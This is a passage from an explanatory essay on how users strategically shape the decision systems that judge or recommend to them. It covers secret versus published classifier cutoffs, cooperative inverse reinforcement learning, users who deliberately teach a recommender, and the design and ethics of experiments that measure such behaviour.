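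In the earlier lending example, secrecy can help at first and then stop helping. Applicants can add up to ten points to their scores, and only those who start at 50 or above will repay. Suppose everyone believes the cutoff is 50, so those who start between 40 and 50 move up to exactly 50. A lender that secretly uses a cutoff of 51 turns all of them away and gets only 1 percent of decisions wrong.

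But the next year's applicants know the cutoff was 51 and aim for it, so the lender has to raise its secret cutoff again. Like the lender that kept retraining, it ends up with a cutoff of 55 and gets 5 percent of decisions wrong, while it would have made no mistakes with a published cutoff of 60.

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. The decision-maker learns from its mistakes. They prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or by the largest number of different starting records that applicants can make look the same. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10.

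Keeping the decision rule secret also hides information from the decision-maker. In the standard model, applicants who know the rule and can't meet it leave their records alone, so the decision-maker sees their original records. Applicants who have to guess the rule may change their records even when it can't help them, and the decision-maker can no longer tell what those records originally showed.

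These are worst-case results for a decision-maker that doesn't randomize and faces applicants in the least favorable order, so they show that secrecy can backfire badly, not that it usually does. In the Kenyan experiment, hiding the formula did protect the ordinary rule, but each challenge lasted less than a week and people had no past formulas to learn from. Secrecy seems most useful for short-lived rules. When a platform keeps the same policy for years, users have plenty of time to study it, and meanwhile the platform has to guess which folk theory each of them is acting on.

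### Treating the user as a teacher

The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated was trying to teach the app to play more punk. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modeled this kind of behavior in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the person's preferences, which the robot doesn't know. The robot starts with a guess, updates it as it watches the person act, and chooses actions to make the shared payoff as large as possible.

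Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences by assuming that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. In the cooperative game, a person can often do better by choosing an action that is slightly worse now but gives the robot more information. A robot that accounts for this can also learn more from each action. Haupt and colleagues say their game can be seen as a version of this one, with a recommender as the robot. But their game has many users, so what the platform learns from one person's behavior depends on how everyone else behaves.

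A platform usually can't tell whether a user is deliberately teaching it their preferences. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared the harm of wrongly assuming that a user is teaching with the harm of wrongly assuming that they aren't.

Suppose an app first offers each viewer a cat video and a dog video. Half the viewers are cat fans, who enjoy only cats, and half are pet fans, who enjoy both equally and want variety. The app then picks a cat feed, a mixed feed or a compromise. The right feed is worth 10 to a viewer, the wrong one is worth 5, and the compromise is worth 9 to everyone.

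A pet fan who isn't thinking about the app picks the first video at random, while one who is teaching the app picks the dog, because a cat fan never would. If the app is designed on the assumption that nobody is teaching, a viewer who picks the cat has a one-in-three chance of being a pet fan, so the app shows her the compromise. If it is designed on the assumption that viewers are teaching, it rules out her being a pet fan and shows her only cats. The table gives the average value of the resulting feeds.

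| | Viewers aren't teaching | Viewers are teaching |
|---|---|---|
| App assumes no teaching | 9.25 | 9.5 |
| App assumes teaching | 8.75 | 10 |

Viewers do worst when the app wrongly assumes they are teaching, because half of the pet fans then see only cats. Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in every game with a shared payoff. Their proof starts with viewers who aren't teaching and an app that correctly assumes they aren't. If the viewers begin to teach, they do so because it improves their feeds, so the payoff can't fall. If the app instead begins to wrongly assume they are teaching, it no longer interprets them in the best way, so the payoff can't rise. Experiments with data from real people supported this result.

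The proof holds only if people who teach the app know how it will interpret them. Someone who is wrong about how the app works may teach it the wrong lesson, and then either assumption could turn out worse. The proof also doesn't cover a platform that profits from keeping people watching longer than they want to.

Assuming that viewers aren't teaching the app may be safe for choosing recommendations, but not for measuring preferences. In the example, the app would estimate that a third of the viewers who pick the cat are pet fans, but if viewers are teaching, none of them are. The recommendations are still fairly good, but a company that used the estimates to track changes in taste would be wrong about many of its users.

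### Measuring how users respond

A platform can run experiments to find out how strategic its users are instead of assuming an answer. For example, it could randomly divide users into three groups. For the first, clicks affect recommendations as usual. For the second, clicks temporarily have no effect, but the platform doesn't tell users this. For the third, clicks have no effect and the platform tells users so.

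The second and third groups start with the same policy and differ only in what they believe, so any early difference in their clicks comes from tactics. If the second group's clicks gradually come to resemble the third's, the platform learns how quickly people notice an unannounced change. A fourth group would complete the design, but the platform would have to lie to them by saying their clicks don't count when they do.

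The third condition could also reveal a missed shift, in which growing caution hides a change in taste. The platform could give one random sample of users a private hour, when clicks don't count, before a new policy starts, and give another sample a private hour some months after. For people like the man in the cooking video example, the click rates would be 60 percent before the policy and 90 percent after, if they believed the promise that their clicks wouldn't count and dropped their caution. To see how much of this change the new policy caused, the platform could compare it with the change among people who stayed on the old policy.

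To forecast behavior under other policies, the platform also has to include beliefs in its model. It could ask a sample of users which signals they think matter, but users with different beliefs may also differ in other ways. Randomly assigning messages that change beliefs helps separate the effect of beliefs from those other differences. Suppose a message raises the share of users who think dwell time matters from 40 to 70 percent and lowers likes by an average of 0.6 per session. If the message affects likes only through this belief, adopting the belief lowers a person's likes by an average of 0.6/0.3 = 2 per session.

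This estimates the effect only for people whose minds the message changed, and they may not be typical. It also covers just one belief, while users have many, including some that won't appear on any questionnaire. Users' beliefs change over time, partly because of the platform's own messages, so the platform would have to repeat the measurement.

### Costs and ethical limits

These experiments make the product worse for some people. Users whose clicks don't count get a feed that doesn't respond to what they do, and some may leave. Participants can also change the beliefs of people in the other groups by telling friends what they learned. The promise of a private hour works only while people trust it, so a company that broke it once would lose the measurement too.

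Cen and colleagues misled people about how a music player worked, but the study lasted a few minutes and participants had little at stake. Misleading customers about how a platform uses their data would be much more serious, so a platform should probably limit itself to true messages, even though this rules out some useful comparisons.

A test can harm users even if it sends them no false messages. In two of the five groups in Meta's experiment, Instagram ran without its filter for topics that people had asked not to see. This matters little for a topic like reality television, but it could matter a great deal to someone who is trying to stop gambling or recovering from an eating disorder. A platform could leave such sensitive topics out of its tests.

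Limits on a test are harder to set when the test measures a change in preferences. To find out whether a policy makes people fonder of gambling, a platform has to try the policy on someone. Keeping the test short and small reduces the harm, but tastes can take months to change, so a short test may end before any change appears.
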